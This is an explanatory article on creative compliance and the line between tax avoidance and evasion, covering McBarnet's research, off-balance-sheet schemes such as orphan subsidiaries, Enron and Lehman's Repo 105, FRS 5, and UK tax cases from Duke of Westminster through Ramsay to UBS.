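# Creative Compliance and the Line Between Lawful Avoidance and Unlawful Evasion

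## What creative compliance is, and how it differs from evasion

Creative compliance means arranging one's affairs to satisfy the words of a law while defeating its purpose. It is most familiar from tax but also occurs in company accounting, employment and trade sanctions, wherever people have a reason to escape a rule and the money or know-how to do so without openly breaking it. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, did much to establish the term through interviews with the lawyers, accountants and officials involved. Evasion, by contrast, means dishonestly breaking a legal duty, usually by hiding or misstating facts.

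McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, gives an example from British finance. National insurance is a compulsory levy on earnings that both employers and employees pay. Employers owed no contributions on shares, so some paid part of their staff's salaries as large bonuses in shares, which staff could turn into cash at once. The government then widened the levy to cover payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Employers switched to fine wine, which has a clear market price and sells quickly but isn't traded on a recognised exchange.

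HMRC's *PAYE avoidance*, a page from the UK tax authority's staff manual, traces the practice to 1985, when the government removed the ceiling on employers' contributions. Employers then owed contributions on the whole of a large cash bonus, while payments in kind remained exempt. A minister's written answer in Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament, lists the kinds of payment that the government later made subject to contributions: a wide range of financial instruments in 1991, exchange-traded commodities such as gold bullion in 1993, and gemstones and duty-unpaid alcohol in 1994. Hansard (1995) records that in April 1995 the Social Security Secretary, replying to a question about salaries paid in antiques and works of art, announced a general rule covering any asset with "trading arrangements" for its resale. Shares in the employer's own company remained exempt until December 1996, so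 McBarnet's order of events, with shares first and wine afterwards, is a simplification.

Employees still owed income tax on the wine, as a Treasury minister pointed out in Hansard (1994), and could only put off paying it until after the end of the year. The lasting saving came from avoiding the employer's contributions.

### How creative compliance works

People who receive a tax bill can pay it willingly, which McBarnet calls committed compliance, or complain and pay it anyway, which she calls capitulative compliance. Inventing expenses, carrying undeclared cash abroad and working off the books are all non-compliance. In creative compliance, lawyers package or repackage a transaction so that it falls outside a rule that would cost their client money, or inside one that would save the client money. The state loses revenue just as it would through non-compliance, but the client can claim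 to have obeyed the law.

A creative complier's claim to be complying makes enforcement harder. McBarnet was writing about the Australian Taxation Office, whose officials try persuasion first and keep sanctions for people who persist in breaking the rules. Officials cannot sanction a creative complier until they have defeated that claim, which may take years in court.

According to McBarnet, the lawyers look for gaps, exemptions and rigid rules. A gap lets them argue, "Where does it say I can't do that?" Exemptions, exceptions and exclusions, which she calls the "ex-files" of law, let people restructure an existing practice so that it qualifies. A precise definition or threshold shows them exactly where to stop. The wine bonus depended on the definition of a traded commodity. The "orphan subsidiary" in company accounts likewise depended on the statutory definition of a subsidiary, since it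 was a company that its parent controlled but that fell just outside that definition.

Her example of the student boilers combines several of these. When the UK government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company paid VAT on the fuel, but could reclaim it as a commercial enterprise. It then sold the residence hot water, which carried no VAT. The residence therefore avoided the tax while still getting its hot water from the same boilers.

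McBarnet thinks precise law helps creative compliers at least as much as the vague law regulators often worry about, because its wording can show them how to avoid it. She attributes creative compliance to two causes. One is the nature of law, since legislators compromise, cannot foresee every case, and use language that can be read in more than one way. The other is an attitude that treats law as "a material to be worked on" rather than a legitimate policy to carry out. In one British tax case, the judges remarked that the scheme had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Later schemes had a carefully minuted business purpose and a longer timetable. McBarnet concludes that new law will not be enough while this attitude lasts. In *Reconceptualising corporate compliance*, Donovan (2016) argues that companies ought to comply with the spirit of the law and that creative compliance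 is not a legitimate business strategy.

It is hard to say how much attitude matters in this explanation. Interviews and case histories show how people build schemes, but they cannot separate the effects of a change in attitude from those of a change in the money at stake. According to HMRC, the bonus schemes followed the removal of the contributions ceiling in 1985. That changed the financial incentive, but it may not have changed anyone's view of the law.

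### Fraud insurance

A scheme also offers what McBarnet (1991) calls "fraud insurance" in *Whiter Than White Collar Crime*, which draws on interviews with 105 accountants, lawyers, judges, bankers, tax officials, scheme promoters and others. Evasion involves intentional concealment, so taxpayers who disclose a complex transaction can argue that they concealed nothing, even if they disclose only the minimum needed to make that argument. A favourable opinion from a barrister, which taxpayers can shop around for, also helps because it suggests that they were trying to find out what the law required. If the scheme fails, they may have to pay the tax, but they are unlikely to face prosecution.

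How well a claim of legal avoidance protects a taxpayer depends partly on prosecutors. TaxWatch's *How 'legal avoidance' means getting away with tax fraud* (2022), a joint paper with a group of British parliamentarians, argues that much supposedly legal or merely unsuccessful avoidance could lead to criminal charges. McBarnet also accepts that the line between avoidance and evasion is not always clear. She cites Australian barristers who owed millions of dollars in tax and went bankrupt. Not paying was plain non-compliance with tax law. But critics suspected that the barristers' families still held the assets, in which case they had used bankruptcy law creatively to escape the consequences of breaking tax law.

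### From ordinary planning to evasion

Choosing the cheaper course for tax reasons is ordinary planning, not creative compliance, when the legislature meant to offer that choice or relief. The leading British statement of this distinction comes from the House of Lords in *IRC v Willoughby* (1997). Professor Willoughby, retiring from a university post in Hong Kong, had put his lump sum into an offshore insurance bond, which UK law did not tax until it matured or another specified event occurred. He could choose the investments to which the insurer linked the bond. The Inland Revenue, HMRC's predecessor, argued that he therefore had the benefits of owning a portfolio without the yearly tax.

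Lord Nolan adopted the test proposed by the Revenue's counsel. Under it, a person who plans (the judges call it "mitigation") takes up an attractive option in the tax legislation and genuinely bears the economic consequences that Parliament attached to it, while a person who avoids tax gets the tax reduction without bearing those consequences. Avoidance is thus a course of action "designed to conflict with or defeat the evident intention of Parliament". Lord Nolan then decided against the Revenue. Willoughby's bond gave him only a contractual right against the insurer, not ownership of the investments, and he would have suffered if the insurer had failed. Lord Nolan also could not see why Parliament would want to tax people differently for choosing their own investments. Both sides could accept the test and still disagree about the bond, because the answer depended on what Parliament had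 intended.

Avoidance uses the legal form of a transaction to escape a burden the law was meant to impose, without hiding the facts. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) describes it as operating within "the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". HMRC separately classifies losses from disagreements with taxpayers about what the law means as "legal interpretation". A taxpayer can read an unclear provision differently from HMRC without having contrived anything.

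In failed avoidance, a court holds that an openly defended scheme does not satisfy even the letter of the law. The tax is due, but there was no dishonesty. *NMB Holdings Ltd v Secretary of State for Social Security* (2000), a High Court case, concerned a later variant of the wine bonus. On seven occasions between 1994 and 1997, the company gave its directors bonuses in platinum sponge, a form of the metal that private investors do not normally buy. It worked out each bonus in cash and bought metal to that value, which stayed in a Hong Kong bank. By the end of the next day, the directors had received the metal and sold it back. Mr Justice Langley found that the company had chosen platinum sponge only because the regulations did not expressly cover it. The company argued that since the rules had closed some gaps, using any that remained must be permitted. Langley rejected that reading, treated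 the bonuses as cash, and held that the company owed the contributions, but he made no finding of dishonesty.

Until such a ruling, nobody can be sure which side of the line a scheme is on. Avoidance and failed avoidance may involve the same conduct, and many schemes survive only because no one contests them.

A sham is a separate category, in which the parties sign documents that appear to create rights and duties they do not intend to create. In *HM Inspector of Taxes v Hitch & Ors* (2001), Lady Justice Arden stressed in the Court of Appeal that artificiality does not make a transaction a sham. People can intend to be bound by a strange and uncommercial contract. A transaction is a sham only if the parties share an intention to be bound by a different arrangement and to mislead outsiders about it. A court may look beyond the documents to determine what the parties intended.

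The Hitch family wanted to sell a farm with development value. On paper, they agreed to lease it for 999 years to a Singapore company in return for a modest rent and an annuity that would begin only decades later or once most of the land had planning permission. A housebuilder paid about £9 million for part of the land to companies run by the family's tax adviser. The annuity never started, but the adviser's companies provided three houses for Mr Hitch's daughters and, at his request, invested in a skiing business. The tax tribunal inferred that the adviser was holding the sale money for the family under some undisclosed arrangement, and Arden held that the tribunal was entitled to call the agreement a sham. Such findings are uncommon in tax cases. In Tax Journal's *What a sham*, a former HMRC officer recalls that the department's specialists explained how strict the legal criteria were,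 and the officer did not get to make the argument.

HMRC's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) defines evasion as deliberately failing to declare or account for what one owes, which requires no elaborate paperwork. "Sham" describes the documents, while "evasion" describes the taxpayer's conduct, so both terms may apply when someone knowingly relies on a sham to mislead the tax authority.

Writers dispute whether these categories rest on any real principle, but they lead to different results. Suppose a self-employed surveyor earns £100,000 in fees.

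| Category | What the surveyor does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | Pays £20,000 into a pension and claims the relief. | She pays less tax now, but cannot spend the £20,000 until she reaches pension age. |
| Avoidance | Buys a scheme of loans and sales that cancel out but leave a £100,000 loss on paper. She sets the loss against her fees and discloses every step. | She pays no tax on the fees, provided the scheme works or nobody contests it. |
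| Failed avoidance | Buys the same scheme and makes the same disclosure. | A court finds no real loss. She owes tax on £100,000, but has not been dishonest. |
| Sham | Signs papers giving her fees to an offshore company, having privately agreed with its director that the money remains hers. | A court looks behind the papers and she owes tax on £100,000. She may also face a fraud charge. |
| Evasion | Leaves the fees off her tax return, knowing that she should declare them. | She owes the tax and risks penalties or prosecution. |

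### Cosmetic compliance and the meaning of compliance

Firms can also comply for show. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, examines American laws that reduce or remove a company's liability for wrongdoing if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct with procedures to back it. Outsiders can easily check that a programme exists, but they have much more difficulty judging whether it works, especially after something has gone wrong. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore copy the outward features of a good programme, continue the misconduct and face a lighter penalty if caught. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere, but finds little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct.

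Cosmetic compliance, unlike creative compliance, leaves the regulated conduct unchanged. NMB Holdings changed the bonus itself so that it could say no contributions were due. An employer that publishes an anti-harassment policy but ignores complaints has done nothing about the harassment, and still breaks the law when it occurs. The two kinds of compliance can overlap where the law requires only the outward structure. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers, and a company whose code has no effect in practice can truthfully say that it has one.

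The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a slower process, in which organisations come to shape what the law means. As *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises her theory, employers responded to civil rights law with practices that appeared to prohibit discrimination but did little to change it, and these practices later influenced how judges understood compliance. The handbook chapter *Constructing the Content and Meaning of Law and Compliance* (2021) describes the sequence more generally: businesses come to accept a view of what the law requires, public officials then come to see it as reasonable, and it finally affects the law itself. McBarnet's creative complier knows what the policy is and works around it, but nobody in Edelman's sequence need be trying to defeat the law. A personnel manager, for example, may sincerely believe that equal treatment consists of having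 a grievance procedure.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more inclined to infer that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had structures like grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. They did so most often when the plaintiff had little clout, or when the case depended on features of the organisation that no one could observe directly. A related analysis, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman), found that employers were much more likely to win when judges accepted the structures uncritically. This is a correlation in written opinions, and some of those employers may have won because they had not discriminated. The rise in deference to these structures is harder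 to explain that way, unless employers' procedures also became more effective over the same years.

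## Off-balance-sheet financing and the substance-over-form accounting rules

A company's gearing is its debt as a percentage of its shareholders' equity. Analysts look at gearing when they value shares, and banks write limits on it into loan agreements to stop managers from borrowing too much. Managers may also have to consult shareholders once gearing reaches a certain level. McBarnet points out that these controls all rely on the accounts. A company that keeps a loan out of them can borrow more than its lenders meant to allow, and its shares may look safer than they are.

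Accountants call this off-balance-sheet financing. It became an evident problem in Britain during the 1980s, according to *FRS 5* (1994), the Accounting Standards Board standard that eventually dealt with it. The asset usually leaves the balance sheet with the loan that paid for it, so readers underestimate what the company owns and owes. Reported profits can also mislead them, for example when a company books a gain on a "sale" that is really a secured loan.

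### How the orphan subsidiary worked

A parent company had to publish group accounts that included the profits, losses, assets and liabilities of its subsidiaries. Under section 736 of the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. An orphan subsidiary was a company that A controlled but that met neither test.

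McBarnet describes one of the simplest ways for company A to control company B without B legally being its subsidiary. B issues ordinary shares and preference shares in equal amounts. A takes the ordinary shares and A's bank takes the preference shares, so A owns exactly half of the equity, not more than half. (The Act did not count shares with a purely fixed return as equity, so the bank's shares needed some further right to participate.) A and the bank each appoint half of the directors, so A does not control the composition of the board. But each of A's directors has two votes, and each of the bank's has one. On a board of four, A's directors can therefore outvote the bank's by four to two.

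B can now borrow money and take risks on A's behalf without its debts or losses appearing in A's group accounts. Companies used such vehicles heavily in the property boom of the late 1980s.

Suppose A has equity of £100 million and debt of £80 million on its own balance sheet, while B has borrowed another £120 million to buy an office block. A reports gearing of 80%. If it included B in its accounts, it would report debt of £200 million and gearing of 200%. If A's loan agreement limits gearing to 100%, A appears to have room to borrow another £20 million, although with B's debt included it is already £100 million over the limit.

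The weakness in the definition was old. In Hansard (1980), an MP complained that Parliament had still not acted on the Jenkins committee's 1962 recommendation to remove anomalies from the test based on owning more than half of the equity.

### The Argyll prosecution

In 1981 a magistrates' court convicted directors of Argyll Foods for including in their group accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired. The directors argued that they effectively controlled the company, that it was in substance a subsidiary, and that including it gave a true and fair picture of the group. After the case the Department of Trade issued a statement stressing that companies had to follow the specific definitions strictly.

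McBarnet recounts that companies later used the case and the statement to justify leaving orphan subsidiaries out of their group accounts. They argued that if directors committed an offence by including a company that fell outside the definition of a subsidiary, the law required them to leave an orphan subsidiary out. Companies that wanted to hide the substance could therefore cite a prosecution that had enforced the letter of the law against people who said they were reporting it.

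A magistrates' decision does not bind other courts, and no official law report covered this one. The Companies Act 1981 (reproduced by vLex) was another obstacle to the argument, because it made the duty to give a true and fair view override the other statutory requirements on the contents of group accounts. By 1988 ministers had moved away from the strict line. In Hansard's *Exposure draft 42*, a minister recalled his department's announcement that August that a true and fair view might require a group to treat a body as a subsidiary even though it was not one in law.

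### Wider definitions and the true and fair override

In Hansard (1987), the government said it would take off-balance-sheet practices into account when it changed company law to implement a European directive on group accounts. The resulting Companies Act 1989 dealt directly with the two-to-one board by counting the votes a parent's directors could cast, not just the number of seats. It also added what McBarnet calls a "catchall", under which a company was a parent if it had a "participating interest" in another undertaking and actually exercised a dominant influence over it, whatever legal form that influence took. Legislators refused to define these terms more closely, to avoid giving creative compliers new wording to exploit.

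The true and fair override worked in two stages. If the detailed rules did not produce a true and fair view, directors had to add the necessary information "in the accounts or in a note to them". If, in special circumstances, a rule was inconsistent with a true and fair view, they had to depart from it and explain why.

Some companies also argued from the wording of the override that they could give the true and fair version in the notes and leave the main figures as the detailed rules produced them. A skilled analyst might read the note and adjust the figures, but a bank's gearing limit normally depends on the main figures, so it would remain ineffective despite the note.

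In Hansard (1992), a minister reported that the 1989 Act had brought some schemes back on to group balance sheets. He planned no further legislation and pointed instead to the standard the Accounting Standards Board was working on.

### FRS 5

That standard, FRS 5, required companies to report the substance of their transactions. When several transactions were designed to achieve one commercial effect, the company had to look at them as a whole and give most weight to the terms likely to matter in practice. The Accounting Standards Board suggested examining what the other party gained from the deal. If a supposed buyer received only a lender's return, the "sale" was probably a loan.

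Under the standard, an orphan subsidiary was a "quasi-subsidiary". It fell outside the legal definition of a subsidiary, but the reporting company controlled it, directly or indirectly, and drew benefits from it that were in substance the same as a subsidiary's. Control meant the ability to direct the vehicle's financial and operating policies in order to gain from its activities. If no one directed the vehicle because contracts had settled every important decision in advance, control belonged to whoever stood to gain or lose from its net assets.

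In the invented example, A's directors can outvote the bank's, and A gains or loses as the office block's value changes. B is therefore a quasi-subsidiary of A, and its £120 million of debt belongs in A's group accounts. Only Parliament could make B a subsidiary in law, so the Board instead required groups to include quasi-subsidiaries in their accounts as the "additional information" needed for a true and fair view. This gave directors an answer to the argument from Argyll.

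McBarnet says FRS 5 took nine years and four drafts to make. The Board's own history covers a little over eight years, from a preliminary document by the accountants' institute in December 1985 to the final standard in April 1994.

Critics caused much of the delay by calling the principle too vague, too uncertain and impractical. Opponents of such broad powers also argued that these powers let regulators condemn a transaction after the event and left too much to an official's judgement. McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, the legal scholar who studied creative accounting with her, call this objection "creative control".

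The critics had a point, because honest accountants could disagree about a transaction's substance. In a securitisation, a lender moves a pool of loans into a separate company, which raises money from investors against them. The lender often keeps nearly all the profit but can lose only a limited amount. When the Board consulted on this in 1991, some respondents wanted the whole pool and its financing on the lender's balance sheet, since the pool would produce the lender's future income. Others wanted to include only the amount the lender could lose. The Board compromised on a "linked presentation", which showed the loans on the face of the balance sheet with the financing deducted from them.

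### How the principle turned back into rules

In 1990 the drafters first added "application notes", which gave guidance on applying the principle to particular transactions, because people who had commented on the previous draft asked for them. FRS 5 came out with five notes, on subjects such as stock held by car dealers and the sale of debts. It eventually had seven, according to the page *FRS 5 Reporting the Substance of Transactions* from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). The Accounting Standards Board stated that a company that observed the relevant note would normally comply with the standard, so a company could concentrate on satisfying the note.

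The 1998 note on the Private Finance Initiative, under which private firms built and ran public facilities such as prisons and hospitals, included a flow chart and lists of factors for deciding whose balance sheet a facility belonged on. If the public body had to pay for a hospital whether or not patients used it, that was evidence that the hospital belonged on the public body's balance sheet, while payments that rose and fell with use were evidence that it belonged on the operator's. The factors helped honest accountants reach consistent answers, but anyone drafting a contract could also use them to see which terms favoured which balance sheet.

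The Board also made an exception for interest-rate swaps. It believed that a lender should use the linked presentation only if investors had no claim on the lender. The securitisation market relied on swaps between the lender and the separate company, which broke that condition. The Board allowed them "with reluctance", subject to strict criteria, partly because the company had no suitable market in which to buy them from anyone else.

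The Board warned that "simple rules, mechanically applied, would result in accounts that do not report substance". McBarnet and Whelan nevertheless found that some people treated the detailed examples as new rules, and therefore as potential material for creative compliance. Court rulings can be treated the same way, as happened with the judges' "all over by lunch" remark in the tax case *Ramsay*.

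### Enforcement by the Review Panel

In 1990, ministers still treated compliance with accounting standards as a matter for the accountancy profession, as one explained when he declined to investigate a company's accounts (Hansard, 1990). The Financial Reporting Review Panel took over the following year. It could ask a court to order a company to revise its accounts and its directors to pay the costs personally. The panel announced that arguments about technical compliance would not deter it if accounts were not true and fair.

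By 2001 it had rarely used these powers. McBarnet reports that it had applied FRS 5 only once, against a small company, and had never used the true and fair override against creative compliance. Instead, it had examined companies that invoked the override to depart from a rule, and had tended to make them follow the rule, even where there was strong opinion that the result would not be true and fair. No director had paid costs, because no case had reached court.

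The small company must have been Associated Nursing Services, which ran 40 nursing homes. The Independent's *Associated Nursing told to revise accounts* (1997) describes the panel's rulings against it as the first under FRS 5. The company had sold two homes and leased them back, and the panel required it to put them back on its balance sheet, which raised its gearing. It had also built homes and sold them to companies that it owned 50:50 with a financial institution, and the panel required it to treat those companies as quasi-subsidiaries. The chief executive called the matter "a grey area" and said that several accounting firms had looked at it, but he gave in because arguing was "not worth the hassle".

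That remark suggests that the panel could get results without going to court. It also had reasons to avoid court. A judge might read a principle narrowly and weaken it for every later case. Even if the panel won, companies might use the judgment in unexpected ways, as they had used Argyll. A company whose reputation the panel had damaged might also claim compensation. The panel's chairman called its powers "draconian". McBarnet suggests that such powers may deter more people if no one tests them, though a power that regulators never use will eventually stop deterring anyone.

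A small number of cases might also mean that companies had stopped misbehaving. McBarnet rejects this as a full explanation because observers could still point to many aggressive practices, but she doesn't count them. Accountancy Age's *Mixed picture for ASB on exclusion of subsidiaries* (1996) reports that the share of companies leaving any subsidiary out of their group accounts fell from 7% in 1990 to 3% in 1996. This suggests that reform improved compliance with the definition of a subsidiary, but a survey of excluded subsidiaries can easily miss vehicles designed to fall outside that definition.

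### Deadlocked joint ventures

The catchall definition in the 1989 Act depended on one company actually exercising a dominant influence. Lawyers responded with the deadlocked joint venture, in which two companies each owned half of a third company and claimed that neither controlled it. Both then left its debts out of their group accounts.

Joint ventures are harder to police than the two-to-one board because they are often genuine. Two oil companies may share a field because neither wants to bear the whole risk, and each may have a real veto. The Associated Nursing rulings show that the panel could look behind an equal split of the shares, at least where the other owner was a financial institution. The Accounting Standards Board's *FRS 9* (1997) reduced the accounting benefit of a real deadlock by requiring each investor to show its share of the venture's gross assets and liabilities on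 the face of its balance sheet.

### Enron and Lehman Brothers

Under American accounting rules in the 1990s, a company could sponsor a special-purpose entity (a vehicle created for a particular deal) and leave it off its own balance sheet if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. That equity had to be at risk, but the entity could borrow the other 97%, even with the sponsor's guarantee.

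Enron, a Texas energy company, used many such entities. In 1997 it created one called Chewco to buy out an outside investor's share in a partnership. Barclays Bank supplied most of Chewco's supposed outside equity, but the deal set aside $6.6 million in cash to protect the bank, so the outside equity at risk fell short of 3%. In November 2001 Enron admitted that Chewco and the partnership should have been in its accounts. Including them added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. Enron went bankrupt the next month, and its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud.

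Enron's vehicle Chewco failed to meet the outside-equity threshold, so it is a better example of evasion than of creative compliance, although critics of precise rules often cite Enron. A stronger complaint is that vehicles that met the threshold could keep large debts off a company's balance sheet with very little outside equity.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, kept much closer to the wording of the rules. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon after at a slightly higher price. Accountants treat this as a loan. But the American rule at the time let a bank record a sale if the cash it received was too little to replace the securities should the other side fail to return them. Lehman therefore handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash and recorded a sale, a practice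 it called Repo 105. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of a quarter, published its figures, and then borrowed again to buy the securities back.

At the end of the second quarter of 2008, Repo 105 removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had found no American law firm willing to confirm that the Repo 105 transfers were true sales. Lehman ran the deals through London, relying on an English firm's opinion under English law. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims against senior executives for misleading accounts, whether or not Repo 105 satisfied the technical rule.

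The extra $5 of securities would have made no difference under the reasoning of FRS 5. Lehman had committed to buying the securities back, and the other side earned a lender's return, so the transaction was a loan. A legal opinion on who owned the securities in the meantime would not have changed that. In *The Failure of Criminal Law*, Copp and Cronin (2015) criticize the criminal law for failing to control off-balance-sheet finance during the banking crisis.

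### The tests in force today

American standard-setters stopped relying solely on the 3% threshold in 2003, and in 2011 they removed the condition that Lehman had used. The main American test for special-purpose entities now depends on who has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's performance, and who bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant to it.

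IFRS 10, the international standard used by listed groups in the UK and the EU, is similar. An investor controls another entity if it has power over the entity, is exposed to variable returns from it, and can use that power to affect those returns. Company A in the invented example would meet all three conditions.

ICAEW's *FRS 5* records that, for other British companies, the standard lapsed for periods starting in 2015 and a general standard, FRS 102, now covers its subject matter. Company law still requires a parent to include its subsidiaries in its group accounts, with exceptions. According to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information service, a parent may leave out a subsidiary that is not material to a true and fair view, but not several that would be material together. That condition prevents a group from dividing a large debt among many small companies and omitting each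 one as immaterial.

Joint ventures still offer a way to keep debt off the balance sheet. Under IFRS 11, an investor that shares control of a joint venture normally reports a single net figure for its share, rather than the gross assets and liabilities that FRS 9 required on the face of the balance sheet. If a venture owns property worth £300 million and owes £240 million, each of two equal owners shows an investment of £30 million and none of the debt, although the notes must give further details. The fairness of this treatment depends on whether the two owners really share control, which an auditor may have to judge from their behaviour as well as their contract.

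## How courts look past the legal form of a tax scheme

The Accounting Standards Board could order companies to report the substance of their transactions, but judges in tax cases had no such standard and had to rely on the tax statutes and earlier decisions. In 1935 the highest courts of Britain and the United States reached different conclusions about whether they could look past a transaction's legal form.

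In the British case, *IRC v Duke of Westminster* (1936), the Duke could not deduct the wages of his gardeners and household staff from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments promised by deed. His solicitors therefore drew up deeds promising employees a weekly sum for seven years, in recognition of past service. On paper, employees could still claim their full wages as well, but a covering letter explained that the Duke expected them to take only enough to bring the total up to their old wage.

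The Revenue argued that the payments were in substance wages. Four of the five law lords held that they were annuities, because the deeds were genuine and an employee who left could still demand the money. Lord Tomlin said that people were entitled to arrange their affairs to owe less tax, and that a court could not put "the substance" in place of the parties' legal rights. Lord Atkin dissented. He read the deed and the letter together and concluded that the staff had agreed to go on working for the same pay as before.

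In *Gregory v Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in a second company. She wanted to sell those shares herself, but she would owe tax on a dividend if her company simply transferred them to her. American law did not tax shares received in a corporate "reorganization", so she created a third company, had the shares transferred to it, and received all of its stock. Within a week she dissolved it, took the shares and sold them, paying the lower tax on a capital gain. Every step met the statutory definition. The Supreme Court accepted that she had a right to reduce her taxes by lawful means, but held that the statute was intended for rearranging a business. The third company had never had any business except to carry out one transfer, so she owed the tax on a dividend.

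### Ramsay

British judges followed *Westminster* for over 40 years, examining each step of a scheme separately. By the 1970s promoters were selling ready-made schemes that relied on this approach.

W.T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of about £188,000 and bought a scheme to produce a matching loss. It bought the shares of an investment company and made that company two loans of £218,750, each at 11% interest. The terms allowed Ramsay, once, to lower the rate on one loan and raise the rate on the other by the same amount. Ramsay cut one rate to zero and raised the other to 22%, which made the second loan much more valuable, and sold that loan for about £391,000. Because the investment company had to bear the cost of the 22% loan, its shares became almost worthless, and Ramsay sold them at a loss of about £175,600.

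Ramsay claimed that the gain on the loan was exempt, because the law did not normally tax a lender's profit on a debt, and that the loss on the shares was deductible. A finance house had supplied the money and got it all back at the end. Apart from fees and other costs, Ramsay was no worse off.

The House of Lords ruled against the company in *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v IRC* (1982). It could have done so solely on its finding that the loan was of a kind whose profits were taxable, but Lord Wilberforce also considered the scheme as a whole. He said that *Westminster* required courts to accept genuine documents, but not to look at them "in blinkers", isolated from the plan they belonged to. He reasoned that capital gains tax dealt with real gains and losses, and that a loss was not real if one step created it and another was always going to cancel it.

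### From a rule about schemes to a reading of the statute

In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984), the Dawson family had agreed in principle to sell their clothing companies to a buyer called Wood Bastow for £152,000. A direct sale would have produced an immediate taxable gain. Instead, the family exchanged their shares for shares in Greenjacket, a new Isle of Man company, which sold the clothing companies to Wood Bastow the same day. The law did not tax an exchange of shares for shares, so the family expected to postpone the tax until they sold their Greenjacket shares. The steps did not cancel each other out, because Greenjacket really owned the clothing companies, if only briefly, and kept the cash afterwards.

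The House of Lords nevertheless taxed the family as if they had sold directly to Wood Bastow. Lord Brightman set two conditions for ignoring a step: it had to belong to a pre-ordained series of transactions and have no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. The capital gains legislation contained neither condition, so this looked like a general rule of tax law that judges had written.

Four years later, in *Craven v White*, the House of Lords limited when courts could combine the steps of a tax scheme. Another family had exchanged shares in their company for shares in an Isle of Man company, which sold the business to a buyer some weeks later. At the time of the exchange, the family were still considering a merger with a different company, and the sale might have fallen through. By three to two, the law lords held that the exchange and the sale were separate transactions. Courts could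 combine steps only if, when the first took place, there was no practical likelihood that the rest would fail to follow. Lord Templeman, dissenting, warned that the decision would revive the tax avoidance industry.

*MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments* (2001) concerned a property company that owed its owner, a pension scheme, more than £40 million in interest. The company could claim a tax deduction only for interest it had paid, and it had no money. The pension scheme lent it the money, which it used to pay the interest. The company still owed as much as before, but it now had a tax loss that a buyer of the company might use. The House of Lords allowed the deduction. It held that paying interest means discharging the debt, which the company had done, and that the source of the money was irrelevant.

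Lord Hoffmann explained that words such as "loss" and "disposal" might refer to commercial ideas, which a court could apply to a scheme as a whole, while a word like "paid" might refer to a legal event that had either occurred or not. On his account, *Ramsay* had always been about the meaning of particular statutory words, and no separate doctrine of substance could override them.

The House confirmed this in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance v Mawson* (2004). A Barclays company paid the Irish gas board about £91 million for a pipeline and leased it back. The money went into a deposit securing the rent, so the board could not use it freely. HMRC's predecessor argued that the money had only gone round in a circle. The law lords looked at the relief Barclays was claiming, an allowance for a business that spends money on equipment for its trade. Barclays traded in leasing, and it had spent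 the money and owned the pipeline. The statute did not make the allowance depend on what the seller did with the price.

Under a test the law lords adopted from a Hong Kong judge, Roberto Ribeiro, a court decides whether the statutory provisions, "construed purposively, were intended to apply to the transaction, viewed realistically". The judge first works out what sort of transaction Parliament was describing, then decides whether the taxpayer's transaction, with all its steps considered together, fits that description. The company in *Ramsay* did not have the real losses the provisions required, but the bank in *Barclays Mercantile* had incurred the expenditure on equipment that Parliament was describing. The law lords also warned against sorting every statutory word into a "legal" or a "commercial" class, which would have given promoters another classification to design schemes around.

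### How advisers used the judgments

Advisers could read each decision as a list of faults to correct. *Ramsay* described a package bought off the shelf, with no purpose but tax, whose steps were completed quickly and left everyone where they started. Promoters responded by recording other purposes in minutes and lengthening timetables, as McBarnet described. The two conditions in *Furniss* were more specific. A board minute recording that an offshore company would hold the family's investments could help show a commercial purpose, and waiting a few weeks before opening negotiations with a buyer could help show that the steps were not a pre-ordained series.

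After *Craven v White*, uncertainty could help protect a tax scheme, and promoters could write some into the contract. The family in that case had not created their uncertainty for this purpose, since they had exchanged their shares in 1976, before *Ramsay*. In *IRC v Scottish Provident Institution* (2004), an insurer and Citibank gave each other options over the same government bonds, intending the two options to cancel out and leave the insurer with a tax loss. They set the prices to leave a small but genuine chance that only one side would exercise its option. The House of Lords disregarded that chance because the parties had included it for no commercial reason. Otherwise, promoters could have protected any scheme by adding a similar contingency.

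Some schemes already under way used the same device. In early 2004 the banks UBS and Deutsche Bank paid bonuses in shares of offshore companies created for the purpose, and employees could later redeem the shares for cash. The income tax rules exempted certain shares on receipt if the employee might have to forfeit them. UBS's employees would have to give up their shares for less than market value if the FTSE 100 share index rose past a set level within a few weeks. The risk was small, and the offshore company held options that would cover most of the loss. Deutsche Bank's employees risked losing their shares if they resigned or were dismissed for misconduct within a short period.

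In *UBS AG v HMRC* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that the exemption applied only to restrictions with a genuine business or commercial purpose. Parliament had written it because shares that an employee might lose are difficult to tax in practice, and Lord Reed saw no reason why it would have wanted to exempt a condition invented to obtain the exemption. He did not treat the bonuses as cash, though the judge in the platinum sponge case had treated metal as money. The employees had received real shares whose value could change, so they owed tax on the value of those shares.

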